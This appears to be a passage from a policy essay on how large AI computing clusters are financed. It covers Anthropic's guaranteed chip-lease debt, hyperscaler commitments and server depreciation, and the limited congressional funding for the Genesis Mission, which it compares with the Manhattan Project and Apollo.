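The largest part pays for chips. A company set up for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion in stages to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, one of the suppliers, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee. The lenders without a guarantee also get repaid last, so the guarantee explains only some of the difference in rates. Another $15.2 billion pays for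 five data centers, and Google has promised to cover part of the rent if the tenant defaults.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Much of the chip deal came together before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and the lenders and Broadcom describe it as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost at least $760 billion. Lenders are therefore already discussing sums close to the price of Aschenbrenner's cluster, though the money would be spread across many sites and several developers.

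If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom and Google would lose sales in the same months that lenders called on their guarantees. Such guarantees reduce lenders' losses when one customer fails, but protect them much less in an industry-wide slump.

Investors showed signs of impatience in the autumn of 2026. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. After an especially bad day on November 5, Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance AI and what it would earn. A lower share price leaves a company's cash untouched but makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares. None of the four had announced a cut in response by the end of October, and Amazon told investors, "We can fund this plan."

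The companies would also find it hard to stop quickly. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, largely leases that haven't started yet. Microsoft's leases of this kind grew from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, by Wachter and Wachter's count. Congress could shrink Apollo by voting it less money each year, but a company that has signed a fifteen-year lease still owes the rent if its plans change. These commitments will therefore hold spending up for a while in a downturn and make the losses worse.

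### Servers that last six years

Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centers between seven and forty. About 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking. If the same fraction applied to all four companies, the equipment they buy in 2026 would cost about $475 billion. That would take roughly $80 billion a year off their profits for six years, and equipment bought in later years would reduce profits further.

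The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford went on producing bomb material long after the wartime construction spending ended, but a cluster's owner would have to keep replacing its servers and networking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that this equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a data center, so a trillion-dollar cluster would contain about $680 billion of it. Replacing it every six years would cost $114 billion a year to keep the cluster from shrinking. That is about 0.35 percent of American GDP, nearly the Manhattan Project's peak share.

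The yearly replacement bill could be lower or higher. If price-performance improves by 35 percent a year, chips with the same capacity will cost a sixth as much after six years, and an owner content with the original capacity could pay less than $20 billion a year. But a rival spending the full amount would then have six times as much computing power. The bill could be higher because newer models may make the chips uneconomical in less than six years. Anthropic's chip lease runs for only five years, and a four-year life would raise the bill to $170 billion a year, about 0.5 percent of GDP.

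The companies justify the spending mainly by saying that customers want more computing than anyone can supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic couldn't add servers fast enough and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years.

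A shortage is good evidence that the new servers will be used, but weaker evidence that they will pay for themselves, because customers may want a great deal of computing at today's prices and much less at a price that covers its full cost. Meta told investors that its Muse models are very expensive to run and that it expects to cut the cost more than tenfold within a year, which would make them profitable once they bring in enough revenue. If Meta is right, the same hardware will serve many more users, and whether the company needs more servers or fewer will depend on how much extra demand the lower cost creates.

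### What Congress has given the Genesis Mission

A government could in principle take over the funding when investors lose patience. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. It asked Congress to fund AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts, but didn't name a sum.

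A year later, on November 24, 2025, President Trump launched his own version, the Genesis Mission, by executive order. It had a different aim, which was to speed up scientific research with AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared its scale to Apollo. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, runs the mission.

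An executive order can't appropriate money, and this one makes the work depend on funding from Congress. The table below shows the order's results as of late November 2026. Several amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice.

| Money for the Genesis Mission | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 budget law, for AI at the Department of Energy | $265 million | Enacted before the order |
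| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Awarded, partly through older programs |
| Call for research projects | about $293 million | 278 projects selected in July 2026 |
| White House request for a new AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | $468 million | Not passed |
| Commitments from about 15 federal agencies | over $5 billion | Promised |
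| Computing, model access and other help from companies | $2.5 billion | Promised |

The $265 million is the clearest case of new public money. It included $150 million for scientific AI models and $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Some of the first awards opened to applicants in 2024, a year before the mission existed. The largest of the 278 projects in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) will receive $60 million over three years to make nuclear power cheaper and faster to build.

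The White House wanted to take the $1.2 billion from unspent balances of the 2021 infrastructure law. The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The Senate's draft figure is a ceiling for work in three offices. Congress has until December 11 to agree on a budget or extend the current one. Darío Gil, the Genesis Mission's director, told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting its impact (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026).

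How much the promised $5 billion adds to spending depends largely on which years it covers and how much of it agencies would have spent anyway. According to Skinner, the Defense Department's part is more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, so the commitments span at least two years.

A program that took 0.4 percent of GDP would cost about $130 billion a year, roughly 280 times the $468 million in the Senate's draft. The four large technology companies spend $468 million on capital equipment about every five hours. Large programs can start small. The Manhattan Project's first estimate was a fraction of its final cost, and Apollo's appropriation in fiscal 1962 was only 0.03 percent of GDP. But Apollo's share was still more than twenty times the share in the Senate draft, and the appropriation came one year after Congress decided to fund the program.

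In June 2009 the House voted 256 to 172 against an amendment that would have started a program for energy independence under the name "Manhattan Project."

### What a government could add

If Congress approved $130 billion a year, that would equal about a third of the amount by which the five hyperscalers raised their capital expenditure in 2026 alone. A program at 0.8 percent of GDP, NASA's peak share, would cost about $260 billion a year. Epoch AI finds that investment in computing infrastructure has roughly doubled from 0.7 percent of GDP since the AI boom began, so private investors have already added almost as much as such a program would.

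The government would also compete with companies such as Google and Microsoft for the same chips. Unless chip factories could expand quickly, some of the government's money would only raise prices or take chips away from private buyers. It didn't have this problem in 1944, when it was the only customer for a bomb plant.

Powers that only a government has might therefore matter more than its money. Berg and Ho's project relied on pooling companies' chips and putting government orders for power equipment first. The US-China Commission likewise asked for the highest defense priority rating for items that AI developers need. A government could also open federal land to data centers or shorten the wait for permits and grid connections, which would help with delays that private money has not removed.

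IFP, a think tank that works on science policy, recommends that the Genesis Mission concentrate on basic science, classified research and problems of national coordination such as the electrical grid. It notes that industry spends so much more on computing that the Department of Energy may do better to coordinate and reduce risk for others. The department also has scientific data that companies can't get elsewhere, from particle accelerators, nuclear sites and decades of experiments. But that data will take a lot of work to prepare for AI, and is useful mainly for science, not for training the largest general models.

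Government guarantees could have a much larger effect on clusters than direct spending. Broadcom's promise made it possible to borrow $30 billion on better terms without Broadcom paying that sum upfront. A federal guarantee could do the same for far larger loans, and lenders would trust it even if the whole AI industry were in trouble. Taxpayers would bear the risk that the expected revenue never arrives, and companies would have less reason to avoid projects that are unlikely to be profitable. The cost would appear in the budget mostly after borrowers defaulted, so a guarantee would be easier to approve than an equally risky grant, but harder to judge.

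A government can also fund a project for years without expecting income from it, as Congress did with Apollo. If private investment collapsed, public money could keep a few large projects going while chips got cheaper. The cost would be high compared with the Genesis Mission but modest compared with what companies spend now.

For a public program like that, Apollo is the better model. The Manhattan Project got its money during a world war from a handful of leaders who didn't ask what it was for. Nobody could hide a peacetime program costing $130 billion a year, and few people would want Congress to fund powerful AI that way. Apollo needed Congress to approve its money in a public vote every year. Its goal was one anyone could understand, and voters could see whether the rockets flew. Gil has asked for something similar, calling the Genesis Mission a "decade-long endeavor" that Congress needs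 to adopt as its own.

A program that depends on yearly funding votes can lose them, as Apollo did before its last astronauts had flown. It also needs a clear endpoint. IFP observes that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Genesis Mission has 26, ranging from fusion energy to digitizing old nuclear records. None of the 26 is to build the largest training cluster. IFP urges the department to choose a few goals with measurable results. The nuclear power goal already comes close, with targets of building reactors twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half.
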